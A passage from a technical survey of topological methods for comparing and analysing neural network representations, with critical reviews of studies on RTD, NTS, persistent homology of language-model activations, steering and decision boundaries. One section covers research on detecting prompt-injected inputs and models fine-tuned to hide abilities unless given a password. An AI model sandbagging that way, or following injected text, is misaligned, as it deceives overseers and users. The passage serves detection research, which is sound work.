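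Barannikov and colleagues followed the second approach in a synthetic test. They took 300 points from a single two-dimensional cluster, split them into 2 to 12 clusters around a circle and compared each result with the original. RTD rose with each increase in the number of clusters, giving a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 1.0. The correlation for CKA was 0.23.

This does not mean that CKA measured the similarity incorrectly. If the split is random, a point's place in the original cluster barely affects where it ends up, so CKA should be close to zero however many clusters there are. The test favours measures that depend on the number of clusters, and CKA was not designed to count them.

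For trained VGG-11 networks, RTD correlated more strongly than CKA with how often two networks' predictions disagreed (0.976 versus 0.818). Ballester and colleagues say more experiments are needed to understand this relationship. RTD was not generally better at predicting behaviour, however. In the appendix to the RTD paper, 1 − CKA tracked error rates better than RTD in all but one test.

Other experiments tracked VGG-11 and ResNet-20 as they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The divergence between a network's current and final activations fell during training. This is a useful check on the divergence, although any reasonable measure of similarity should show the same convergence.

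In *RTD-Lite*, Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether similarity measures could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and, for each layer of one network, used each measure to pick the most similar layer of another. RTD picked the right layer 98% of the time and CKA 96%. Both scores are so close to 100% that the test hardly distinguishes the two measures.

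### A version for components only

The full divergence is expensive because it needs triangles. RTD-Lite keeps only the part that concerns components, which is a difference between the lengths of two minimum spanning trees:

RTD-Lite(A, B) = length of A's tree − length of the combined graph's tree.

In the example with four pictures, A's tree has edges of length 1, 1 and 4, and the combined graph's tree has three edges of length 1. RTD-Lite is therefore 6 − 3 = 3. This is half the full value because RTD-Lite leaves out the ring.

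RTD-Lite also matched 98% of layers correctly, about six times faster than full RTD. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, RTD-Lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36, while full RTD ran out of memory. Tulchinskii and colleagues used RTD-Lite as a training loss to help an autoencoder keep the structure of the data it compresses.

The cluster test went less well. RTD-Lite fell as the number of clusters rose. Tulchinskii and colleagues attribute this to the clusters around the circle tending to form a single cluster again. The rescaling probably contributes too. It divides the distances in each cloud by their 90th percentile, which is about 3 in the original cloud and about 20 in the split ones, so neighbours within a split cluster end up much closer together than neighbours in the original. The difference is greatest with two clusters, because each then contains the most points.

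This result also changes how to interpret full RTD's perfect score. Full RTD in dimension 1 is the sum of RTD-Lite and a part due to loops. If the sum rises while RTD-Lite falls, the rise must come from loops, so the test does not show that RTD responds to the number of clusters itself.

### Symmetric and rank-based variants

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, identify further problems with RTD. Its values in the two directions can differ greatly, as in their test with two clusters, where the difference was 13.1. It has no upper limit, it tends to grow with the number of inputs, and a few pairs of inputs can produce bars long enough to dominate the total.

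The symmetric version, SRTD, adds a second combined graph that uses the longer of the two distances for each pair. An edge appears in this graph only once it is in both models' graphs. SRTD measures the difference between the two combined graphs, so it needs only one calculation. SRTD-lite, the version for components, is again the difference between the total lengths of two spanning trees, which is 14 − 3 = 11 for the four pictures. Unlike RTD-Lite, both SRTD and SRTD-lite rose with the number of clusters.

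SRTD still has no upper limit, so Wang and Hu also propose normalised topological similarity (NTS), which uses ranks instead of lengths. They take every pair of inputs that forms an edge in either model's spanning tree and calculate the rank correlation between these pairs' distances in the two models. The score runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the units of distance. A variant, NTS-M, replaces each distance with the scale at which the two inputs first belong to the same component.

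The trees for the four pictures contain five different pairs. The distances for these pairs are 1, 1, 4, 5 and 5 in model A and 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 in model B, so NTS is −1. NTS-M is −0.67.

Wang and Hu compared ten small eight-layer convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With both CKA and NTS, similarity declined steadily with the distance between layers. SRTD-lite gave irregular results, and in some cases the first layer appeared closer to the last than a middle layer did. NTS and SRTD-lite both showed a sharp change at the final pooling layer, which averages over image positions, but CKA did not. Wang and Hu present this as a functional change that geometric comparison does not detect. Their interpretation would be more convincing with a test of whether the change affects predictions.

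They also compared 17 language models, using the final token's vector for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. Most pairs of models outside the Llama family had a CKA above 0.8, which made the families hard to tell apart, whereas NTS scores were more spread out. One of the models, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Its similarity to the Qwen2.5 family was low by CKA but high by NTS.

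This is the clearest case in which a topological score detected a relationship between real models that CKA missed. However, Wang and Hu chose the layer that separated the models best, and they describe standardising the units only for NTS. A few units with very large activations can dominate CKA, so both measures should use standardised activations. NTS also differs from CKA by using ranks and by selecting pairs from spanning trees. A rank correlation over all pairs would show whether the trees matter. In the small convolutional networks, that simpler measure gave the same steady decline across layers as NTS.

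### Topological representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a standard method in neuroscience, compares two representations by correlating all their pairwise distances. Researchers show the same images to a person and a model, compute a table for each of the distances between its responses to different images, and correlate the two tables.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, modify the distances before comparing them. They argue that differences among very small distances are mostly noise, and that differences among very large ones vary between individuals without affecting what the representation does. With a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, a distance d becomes

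- 0 if d ≤ l;
- (d − l) / (u − l) if l < d < u;
- 1 if d ≥ u.

If l is zero and u is the largest distance, the method is ordinary RSA. If the thresholds are close together, the table records little more than which inputs are neighbours. The method does not compute homology, so it is topological only in this looser sense. Another version uses geodesic distance, measured along paths whose steps each join a pair closer than u.

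Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrated the difference between the versions with a 40-point figure eight, drawn either flat or bent, with its strands either crossing or narrowly missing each other. Making the strands cross changes the number of loops from one to two but hardly moves any point. Ordinary distances grouped the shapes mainly by whether they were bent, while path lengths grouped them mainly by whether the strands crossed, because a crossing creates shortcuts between many pairs of points.

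For a test on real data, they used brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images. They tried to identify which of eight visual regions a table came from by comparing it with the other participants' average tables. Settings that emphasised topology and settings that emphasised geometry did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.434). The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles, though other settings did about as well. Accuracy fell significantly when both thresholds were so low that only very close neighbours counted and the table lost information about medium distances that helped to distinguish the regions.

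They ran a similar test on ten convolutional networks trained from different starting weights, identifying the layers of each network from the average tables of the other nine. The topological version again matched ordinary RSA. It can therefore ignore much of the variation in distance without losing accuracy, but these tests give no reason to expect it to be more accurate.

### Comparing diagrams without matching inputs

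Some researchers compare persistence diagrams directly, even though this discards the identity of the inputs. Purvine and colleagues measured the sliced Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of ResNet-18 layers. This distance is computed by projecting both diagrams onto lines at many angles, finding the Wasserstein distance on each line, where it is easy to compute, and combining the results.

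The experiment used 100 networks trained from different starting weights and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The pattern of distances between layers was almost the same whether the layers came from one network or two. On average, a layer's distances to the layers of its own network correlated at about 0.91 with its distances to the layers of another network.

The measure did worse at detecting the removal of principal components from a layer's activations. Purvine and colleagues recorded how far the diagram moved as they removed components, and counted a change as detectable only if it exceeded the average distance to the same layer in the other 99 networks. How much they had to remove to produce a detectable change depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they conclude that the measure fails this test, as CKA does.

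Its consistency across networks may also have a simple cause. Purvine and colleagues do not describe any rescaling between layers. In their Mapper graphs of ResNet-18 using random positions, the clustering radius, which they derived from nearest-neighbour distances, ranged from 4.22 to 8.71 across layers. If the spacing between points differs this much, it will strongly affect the H0 diagrams, and comparing each layer's average nearest-neighbour distance might produce much the same pattern.

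Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, compare large collections of models that differ in architecture, settings or training data. Their method, PRESTO, has four steps:

1. Compute each model's vectors for a data set and, if desired, divide them by the approximate width of the cloud.
2. Project them to a few dimensions, using either principal components or several random projections.
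3. Compute persistence diagrams from alpha complexes, which are much smaller than Vietoris–Rips complexes in low dimensions.
4. Convert the diagrams to persistence landscapes, averaging them if there are several projections.

PRESTO measures the distance between two models by summing the distances between their landscapes over homology dimensions. Because the inputs need not match, it can also compare models of different data sets. Wayland and colleagues use PRESTO to find unusual models, to group similar settings so that fewer need testing, and to measure how sensitive a model is to each setting. In their opening example, an autoencoder designed to separate the factors that vary in its data, such as position and colour, did so only with the right learning rate and normalisation setting.

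The sensitivity to a setting is the standard deviation of the landscapes' norms when that setting changes and the others stay fixed. This measure can miss real changes because the usual L2 norm does not depend on where bars begin. A setting that moved a loop's bar from 0.2–0.4 to 1.0–1.2 would appear to have no effect. The distance between landscapes would detect that change, but not a change in how the inputs are grouped. In the example with four pictures, the PRESTO distance between the model that groups by colour and the model that groups by object is zero.

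## Measuring the topology of language model activations

A language model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activation vectors for a 100-token prompt. If the model has 7 or 8 billion parameters, each vector has about 4,000 coordinates. Most topological studies keep only the final token's vector at a few layers. With one point per prompt, a cloud may contain only a few hundred points, far fewer than the number of coordinates in each point.

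This affects simpler methods as well as topological ones. The usual simple method is a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property of the input from its activation vector. When a cloud has no more points than coordinates, a probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. Distances can also be less informative, as they were for the noisy circle in 50 dimensions.

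Malhotra and colleagues tested their method on structureless data, using random Gaussian points matched to their activations in number and dimension. These points produced about 238 loops and an H0 persistence entropy of about 5.07, the highest possible for the 159 finite bars of a 160-point subsample (ln 159 ≈ 5.07). The fine-tuned models had entropies close to this maximum. Neither hundreds of loops nor a high entropy is therefore evidence of structure by itself.

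### Changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra and colleagues followed four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning. They trained separate copies of each model to be helpful, to be harmless or to be both, using answers that human raters had preferred. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Save the model every 50 or 100 training steps, and every 5 steps in a separate analysis of the earliest stage.
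2. Run 250 prompts from each of three categories through every saved version, and record the final token's vector at five evenly spaced layers.
3. Draw 64 subsamples of 160 points from each cloud and compute their persistence diagrams up to H1, using Euclidean distance.
4. Reduce each diagram to 41 numbers, of which 19 describe H0, 21 describe H1 and one is the ratio of loops to components. Average them over the subsamples.
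5. Measure the change between successive versions as the 2-Wasserstein distance between their H1 diagrams.

In every model, this distance rose, peaked and fell early in training. The peak came at about step 20 in Gemma-3-1B and at steps 5 to 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. To test whether the timing was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the saved versions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training objective, a significantly larger share of the total change fell in the first third of training than in the shuffled data. Three of the models showed the same early peak when retrained with different random seeds.

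An early peak is to be expected if the weights also change fastest at the start. Measuring how far the weights moved between the same versions would test this. Malhotra and colleagues compared topology with the movement of the clouds' mean, their total variance and the average distance between points. All three measures showed the early burst but then fell back quickly, while the distance between H1 diagrams stayed higher. They conclude that persistent homology tracks a continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss.

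Another possibility is that the Wasserstein distance adds up noise from hundreds of short bars, whereas small random movements largely cancel out in a mean or a variance. Because the prompts are the same at every stage, a fairer comparison would be the average distance each prompt's vector moves between versions, which also accumulates small movements but requires no topology.

The evidence that different training objectives produce different topology is weaker. In the full-length runs, a few H1 statistics differed between objectives by one to two standard deviations in Gemma-3-1B. But each objective had only one such run, so the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. For the early stage, the researchers trained three of the models three times per objective and found no statistically significant difference between objectives (p = 0.92 to 0.998).

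Topology sometimes changed without a visible change in behaviour. The three models without earlier instruction training refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout, although their H0 entropy fell. Phi-3-mini, which already had such training, came to refuse between 8% and 40%, depending on the objective, and its H0 entropy rose. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this contrast to the models' starting points, but only one model had earlier instruction training, so it could equally be a peculiarity of Phi-3-mini.

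The change in the model's next-token probabilities is a finer measure of behaviour than refusal, and it showed that the outputs of the other models were changing too. Topological change peaked at the same saved version as this measure in four of nine runs, and one version earlier in the other five. A lead of one version is only five training steps, the smallest the experiment could detect, so these results give little reason to expect topology to provide early warning of changes in behaviour.

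### Ordinary and adversarially influenced activations

Malhotra and colleagues based their 41-number summary on one in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025), although the two differ in content. The earlier summary has 10 numbers describing H0 and 31 describing H1. Fay and colleagues used it to compare ordinary inputs with inputs containing text that an attacker had inserted to redirect the model. They studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 final-token vectors per condition at each layer they examined.

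| Quantity | Change under adversarial influence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean H0 death | Rises | None |
| Number of loops | Falls | Reverses in the last layer of Phi3-mini; varies by layer in LLaMA3 70B |
| Mean lifetime of loops | Rises | Reverses in the last layer of Mixtral |

Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression because it has fewer but larger features. The name is easy to misread, since the points are further apart when the mean H0 death is higher.

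Much of the pattern could come from this spreading alone. In the last layer of LLaMA3 8B, loops under adversarial influence appeared 18.3 units later on average and died 18.9 units later, so their lifetimes grew by only 0.6. Dividing each cloud's distances by their average would show how much of the difference comes from shape. The points may spread out simply because the inserted text adds new topics, which makes the inputs more varied.

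The most important of the 41 numbers was the mean H0 death, which is the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree. The average distance to the nearest neighbour would probably show a similar difference. In a related check in their appendix, Fay and colleagues measured the change in each activation vector relative to a baseline. The average cosine distance between these changes was usually higher under adversarial influence in the deeper layers, though not in the middle layers of LLaMA3 70B.

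They then trained a logistic regression on the barcode summaries, after removing numbers that correlated strongly with others. The regression identified the condition with 100% accuracy at every layer tested in all six models. For comparison, they trained three linear classifiers on raw activation vectors from Mistral 7B. These were 87% to 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and at least 99.5% accurate at the later layers.

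The comparison is uneven because each linear classifier labels a single input, whereas the topological classifier labels a cloud of 4,096 inputs from the same condition. If some measurement differs between the conditions by a tenth of its standard deviation, a threshold halfway between the two means classifies a single input correctly only 52% of the time. For the average of 4,096 independent inputs, the same threshold is correct about 99.9% of the time. A very slight difference between the conditions is therefore enough for perfect accuracy on clouds.

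The subsamples also overlap, because 64 subsamples of 4,096 require 262,144 draws per condition and the collection has only about 62,000 examples across both conditions. The same inputs can therefore appear in both the training and test data. A fairer test would keep the training and test inputs separate and give both methods the same clouds, with the linear classifier using each cloud's average vector.

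Fay and colleagues say their main aim is to explain the difference between the conditions rather than to detect it more accurately. An explanation would require the pattern to hold across different kinds of influence, and their second experiment casts doubt on this. They fine-tuned two models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. In LLaMA3 8B, loops appeared at larger scales when the abilities were hidden, at all five layers reported. In Mistral 7B, only the first two layers showed this pattern, and the last three showed the reverse. The classifier was still perfectly accurate, so the two states differ, but not in a consistent way.

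Another of their analyses does work on single inputs. It plots each unit as a point in the plane, with its activations in two consecutive layers as coordinates. Most units lie near the diagonal because their activations change little between layers, and loops form around the units farther from it. In Mistral 7B, the total persistence of loops was higher for ordinary inputs in the early layers and higher for influenced ones from about layer 12. There was no such crossover in Phi3-mini.

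Shuffling the units removed the difference between conditions in Mistral 7B, so the difference depends on how individual units change from one layer to the next. But shuffling also destroys the correlation between the two layers' activations, so the correlation coefficient, which is much easier to compute, might separate the conditions equally well.

### Choosing a steering direction

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. The standard vector is the difference between the mean activations for two sets of prompts. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) argue that if one set contains several distinct groups, its mean can hide the differences between them. They use H0 to look for these groups.

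Their two sets are harmful prompts, which the model normally refuses, and harmless ones. They reduce the dimension of both sets with the same PCA, compute an H0 diagram for each, and match the two diagrams. They then select the components of the harmful set that have a long lifetime and no close match in the harmless set's diagram. For each selected component, they take the points that belong to it just before it merges with another. They subtract the mean of the nearest harmless points from the mean of these points, then average the differences across components to get the steering vector.

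Since the method uses only H0, its topological part amounts to single-linkage clustering plus a rule for selecting clusters. Comparing its clusters with those from an ordinary algorithm such as k-means would show whether persistence improves the selection.

Guérand and Nguyen compared the two vectors by projecting the activations of held-out prompts onto each one. They scored each vector by dividing the gap between the two sets' mean projections by the standard deviation of all the projections together.

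| Model | Difference of means | Topological vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.499 | 1.249 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.948 | 1.966 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.981 | 1.987 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.977 | 1.983 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.974 | 1.979 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.972 | 1.974 | 0.001 |

If the two sets are the same size, this score cannot exceed 2, because widening the gap also increases the standard deviation. In five of the six models, the plain difference of means already separated the prompts with a score close to this maximum.

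The small gains may also be partly due to selection. For each model, the researchers tried 13 layers and reported the layer with the largest gain on the held-out prompts. Even if neither vector were better on average, the largest of 13 differences would usually be positive. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they tuned the settings and repeated the run with five random seeds. All five runs showed gains, between 0.0075 and 0.0127, so the advantage there seems stable but tiny.

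Gemma 2 is the exception. Its score for the difference of means could be low because a few units with very large activations dominate the means. Standardising the units first, or using the direction that a linear probe finds, might give the same improvement without topology.

The behavioural test compared topological steering only with no steering, not with difference-of-means steering, so it cannot show whether topology helped. On harmful prompts, one judge model rated 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe without steering and 69% with it. Another judge's figures were 1% and 3%. The increase is puzzling because the method is supposed to push activations towards refusal. The researchers also used these judges' results to choose the final settings, which probably exaggerates the effect.

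### Circles of weekdays and months

Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, so their activations might be expected to form a circle, whereas the clouds above had no known shape to look for. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for both without persistent homology. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the weekdays and months lay in calendar order around a circle, usually in the second and third principal components.

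Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and trained a linear probe to predict the starting day's position on a circle from the first five principal components of the activations. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day. Persistent homology could not have provided this evidence, because it describes activations without changing them.

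Persistent homology could have confirmed that the points form a ring, but it would have revealed little about what lies between the days. Seven points equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 are 0.87 from their neighbours. Their loop appears at that scale and lasts until 1.95, when every pair of points is connected. A circle densely covered with points has a loop from nearly 0 to about 1.73. Both loops are prominent, so a long H1 bar does not show that the ring is continuous. H0 does distinguish the two cases. If each day forms a tight cluster, six bars end at about 0.87, whereas all the finite bars of the densely covered circle are very short. A histogram of the points' angles would also distinguish them.

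Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekdays form a continuous ring. In Mistral 7B, "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, naming a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

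They also moved activations halfway towards the next or previous day, which changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activations equally far in a direction outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved an early layer's activation around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays.

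Gupta and colleagues also examined weekday names at the end of excerpts from web pages. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Scatter this large could easily prevent persistent homology from detecting the loop. Most of it came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. The researchers put each weekday into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the excerpt's seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven distinct clusters. Here, controlling for context matters more than choosing between PCA and topology.

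Researchers have applied persistent homology directly to circles in small models trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. These models can show grokking, which means they memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and Wang (2026) computed persistence diagrams of the vectors representing the input numbers. The longest H1 lifetime and the total H1 persistence rose sharply during grokking, and control experiments linked the rise to generalisation rather than memorisation.

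Earlier work had found circular representations in such models, so the new result mainly confirms them and shows when they form. Tang and colleagues argue that persistent homology combines local and global information that Fourier analysis and local intrinsic dimension capture separately. But Fourier analysis also gives the frequencies at which the numbers wrap around, which can't be read from the length of an H1 bar.

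*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) uses persistent homology to check that a loop in a PCA plot also exists in the full activation space. This is sensible because a projection can create a false circle. Engels and colleagues mention that GPT-2's vectors for token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle when viewed along its axis. A helix has no loop, and persistent homology can show this if the turns are far enough apart. Plotting a third principal component may be enough to show it too.

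Grande and Meilă (2026) point out in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* that detecting a loop does not identify the variable that changes around it. In their method, the user supplies a list of candidate variables, such as angles or phases, and the algorithm selects those that account for the loops. It can also report that no candidate explains a loop. They tested it on synthetic data, simulated molecules and recordings of brain cells that respond to the direction of an animal's head. The method would be more useful for a loop that nobody had predicted than for the weekday loop, where the labels already supply the obvious candidate.

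## Estimating the shape of a decision boundary

Researchers who want to estimate a decision boundary usually have only labelled inputs to work with, and know that the boundary passes somewhere between inputs with different labels. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, build a simplicial complex from such inputs to stand in for the boundary. For two classes and a scale t, the construction has three steps:

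1. Join two points of opposite classes if they are at most t apart.
2. Join two points of the same class if they share a neighbour from step 1.
3. Fill in every set of points that are all joined to one another.

This is the plain labelled Vietoris–Rips complex. Points with no neighbour in the other class stay isolated, and the Betti numbers exclude them because they give no information about the boundary. The complex approximates the boundary between the classes in the data if the labels are the true ones, or a network's boundary if the labels are that network's predictions.

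The Betti numbers of the classes cannot replace those of the boundary, so the earlier measurements of how a class changes shape inside a network don't give the shape of the boundary. In one example from Ramamurthy and colleagues, one class has (β₀, β₁) = (1, 0) and the other has (2, 2), but the boundary between them is a single loop with (1, 1).

### Two rings of points

Suppose eight points of class A lie on a circle of radius 1 and eight points of class B lie on a concentric circle of radius 2. Both sets are spaced at 45° steps, with a B point directly outside each A point. The natural boundary is a circle between the rings. The distance between an A point and a B point separated by an angle θ is √(5 − 4 cos θ), which is 1 at 0°, 1.47 at 45° and 2.24 at 90°.

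| Scale t | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.47 | 8 | 0 |
| 1.47 to 2.24 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.24 and above | 1 | 0 |

At t = 1, each point joins its partner in the other class, which makes eight separate edges. At t = 1.47, each point also joins the two points next to its partner. Points of the same class now share a neighbour if they are one or two places apart, so the pieces connect into a ring. At t = 2.24, each point also joins the points two places away from its partner on either side. Any two points of the same class then share a neighbour, so step 3 fills the ring.

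With four points per class at 90° steps, the loop never appears. The four edges that form at t = 1 connect to one another at t = 2.24, but at that scale every pair of points in the same class shares a neighbour. In this arrangement the loop needs at least seven points per class. With six, three same-class edges, each spanning 120°, go all the way round the circle, and step 3 fills the triangle they form. With very many points, the loop lasts from about t = 1 to t = 1.73.

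### Adjusting to local scale

A single value of t works badly when boundaries differ in size. Suppose the data also contain a copy of the two rings, ten times as large and far from the originals. The small loop lasts from t = 1.47 to 2.24 and the large one from 14.7 to 22.4, so no value of t shows both loops.

Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore give each point its own scale ρ, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the other class. Step 1 then joins points i and j of opposite classes if their distance is at most

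κ √(ρᵢ ρⱼ),

and κ replaces t as the quantity that grows. With k = 3, every ρ is 1.47 in the small rings and 14.7 in the large ones. Both loops then last from κ = 1 to κ = 1.52.

The researchers tested this on a data set whose boundary consists of 25 circles in five sizes. The plain complex found all 25 loops, but in five groups that appeared at different scales. With local scaling, the 25 loops had similar births and lifetimes, and the only spurious loop disappeared almost immediately. On a smaller data set with two circles, the plain complex did not give both correct Betti numbers at any scale, whereas the locally scaled one did from just above κ = 1 to just below 1.2.

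These data sets are two-dimensional and have clear gaps between the classes. Local scaling also removes information that might matter, because a tiny island around a few mislabelled points can look as persistent as a large region.

### Conditions for recovering the boundary

The theoretical guarantee applies to a related construction, the labelled Čech complex. It keeps only the points of one class within a distance γ of the other, and joins a set of them if the balls of radius ε around them all share a point. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that this complex has the same homology as the boundary if the sample is good enough. They have no such theorem for the Vietoris–Rips versions, which they use in the experiments because the Čech version takes too much computation.

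How good the sample must be depends on τ, which measures how tightly the boundary bends and how close separate parts of it come to each other. For a circle, τ is the radius. Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, state the conditions most clearly:

- The classes overlap only within a distance w of the boundary.
- Every point of the boundary has sample points of both classes within γ/2.
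- w + γ is less than (√9 − √8)τ, or about 0.17τ.

The ball radius ε must also lie in a certain range. If the points used lie within a distance r of the boundary and leave no gaps larger than r, the range is

(r + τ ± √(r² + τ² − 6rτ)) / 2.

For r = 0.1τ, the interval runs from 0.23τ to 0.87τ. It shrinks to a single value at r = (√9 − √8)τ, which is where that constant comes from.

The two rings do not meet these conditions. If the boundary is the circle of radius 1.5, each class needs points within about 0.13 of it, but all the points are 0.5 away. The loop appears anyway, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

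For images, the conditions cannot be met in practice. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Even for a sphere of radius τ, one of the simplest closed boundaries, placing a sample within 0.17τ of every point takes more than 10⁵⁹⁹ samples in 784 dimensions. Far fewer are needed if the images lie near a low-dimensional surface and only the part of the boundary that crosses this surface matters. But nobody knows that surface or the value of τ, so the conditions cannot be checked for images, just as they cannot be checked for activations.

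### Choosing a pre-trained classifier

Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted a way to choose from a collection of trained models without running each one on the new data. They made 45 two-class problems from the ten classes in each of the image collections MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and trained a convolutional network on each problem. To measure a network's complexity, they labelled the test images with its predictions, built the locally scaled complex and added up the Betti numbers over all values of κ. They measured the data's complexity in the same way, using the true labels.

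Their example is the task of telling 0 from 4 in MNIST, which has a complexity of 479.

| Network trained on | Complexity | Accuracy on 0 versus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 versus 4 | 479 | 99.95% |
| 0 versus 9 | 525 | 96.08% |
| 0 versus 5 | 1,058 | 63.41% |

They then treated each of the 45 problems as new data. In all three collections, the five networks closest to the data in complexity were more accurate on average than the five furthest from it. The advantage came from avoiding networks more complex than the data. Among networks less complex than the data, choosing a close match made no significant difference on MNIST and was slightly worse than choosing a much simpler network on the other two collections.

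However, complexity cannot make a network suitable. Swapping a classifier's two outputs leaves its boundary and complexity unchanged but turns an accuracy of 96.08% into 3.92%. The network trained on 0 and 9 probably works on 0 and 4 because a 4 looks like a 9. If the 45 candidates included the network trained on the problem itself, as they do in the example, that network would also raise the average for the closest five.

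The published MNIST complexities for the data and for the networks are identical in all 45 problems. This is surprising because the networks averaged 99.61% accuracy, and the few labels they got wrong should have changed at least some of the values. Whatever the reason, the MNIST experiment effectively compared data sets with one another.

The values are highest for pairs of digits that are easy to confuse. The value for 4 versus 9 is 2,396, compared with 162 for 0 versus 1. The values may mainly reflect how much the two classes mix. The error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier would measure this mixing directly, but the experiment did not include it. The next section explains model selection by topological uncertainty, which uses a network's internal activity instead of its boundary.

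### Saving labels with active learning

Only the labels near the boundary affect the complex, so labelling every point is wasteful. Li and colleagues choose which points to label as they go. They link nearby unlabelled points into a graph and label random points until they have one from each class. They then find the shortest path between two points with different labels and label its midpoint. Whichever label the midpoint gets, one half of the path still has different labels at its ends, so they can repeat the step until they find a link that crosses the boundary, which takes about ten labels for a path of 1,000 points.

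They prove an upper limit on the number of labels this requires. Apart from the initial random search, it is

n · p · (⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1),

where n is the number of points and p is an upper bound on the share of the data that lies near the boundary. For 2,000 points the last factor is 12. The guarantee is therefore better than labelling everything only if p is below about 8%. Real savings can be larger, because many searches end early.

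In a test with 2,000 points and a boundary made of two circles, active learning reproduced the H1 diagram of the fully labelled data after labelling half the points. Random labelling approached it more slowly. The researchers used the true boundary to set the distance for linking points, which would not be possible with real data.

They also applied the method to model selection on three problems: genuine and forged banknotes, the MNIST digits 1 and 8, and the CIFAR-10 classes automobile and ship. They labelled 15% of a pool of data and picked the classifier whose H1 diagram was closest in bottleneck distance to that of the labelled points. In a second version, they averaged this classifier's output with that of the one that made the fewest errors on the same labelled points. The table gives test errors for selection among neural networks with one to six layers. The three figures for active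 learning come from graphs that link each point to its 3, 5 or 7 nearest neighbours.

| Data | Topology, random labels | Topology, active labels | Averaged, random labels | Averaged, active labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 43.2% | 43.2%, 37.3%, 10.6% | 0.7% | 0.4%, 1.3%, 0.7% |
| MNIST | 2.0% | 1.5%, 1.8%, 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.0%, 1.3%, 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.9% | 30.6%, 30.6%, 31.9% | 26.5% | 25.6%, 26.5%, 26.2% |

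Active labelling helped in some cases and hurt in others. Averaging the classifier chosen by topology with the one that had the fewest errors made a larger difference. On banknotes, a network chosen by topology from random labels was little better than guessing, while the average was wrong less than 1% of the time. Most of that improvement must come from the classifier with the fewest errors. Li and colleagues don't report how well that classifier does alone, although it needs the same labels and no topology. Comparing it with the average would show whether the H1 diagram improves accuracy.

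### Removing weak pieces of boundary during training

The methods so far measure a boundary after training. In *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018) try to simplify the boundary during training by penalising extra components. They represent a two-class classifier as a function f that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary is the set where f = 0.

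The robustness of a component of the boundary is the smallest change to f that removes it, where the size of a change is its largest effect on any input. In one example, a small loop encloses a region where f falls to −0.55. Raising f by a little over 0.55 inside the loop would remove the region. Lowering f along a path from the loop to the main boundary would also remove the loop, by merging the two. The path that needs the least lowering peaks at a saddle where f = 0.21, so the loop's robustness is only 0.21. Another loop of similar size has a robustness of 0.83. The weaker loop is supported by only a few training points, which can't be seen from its size and shape.

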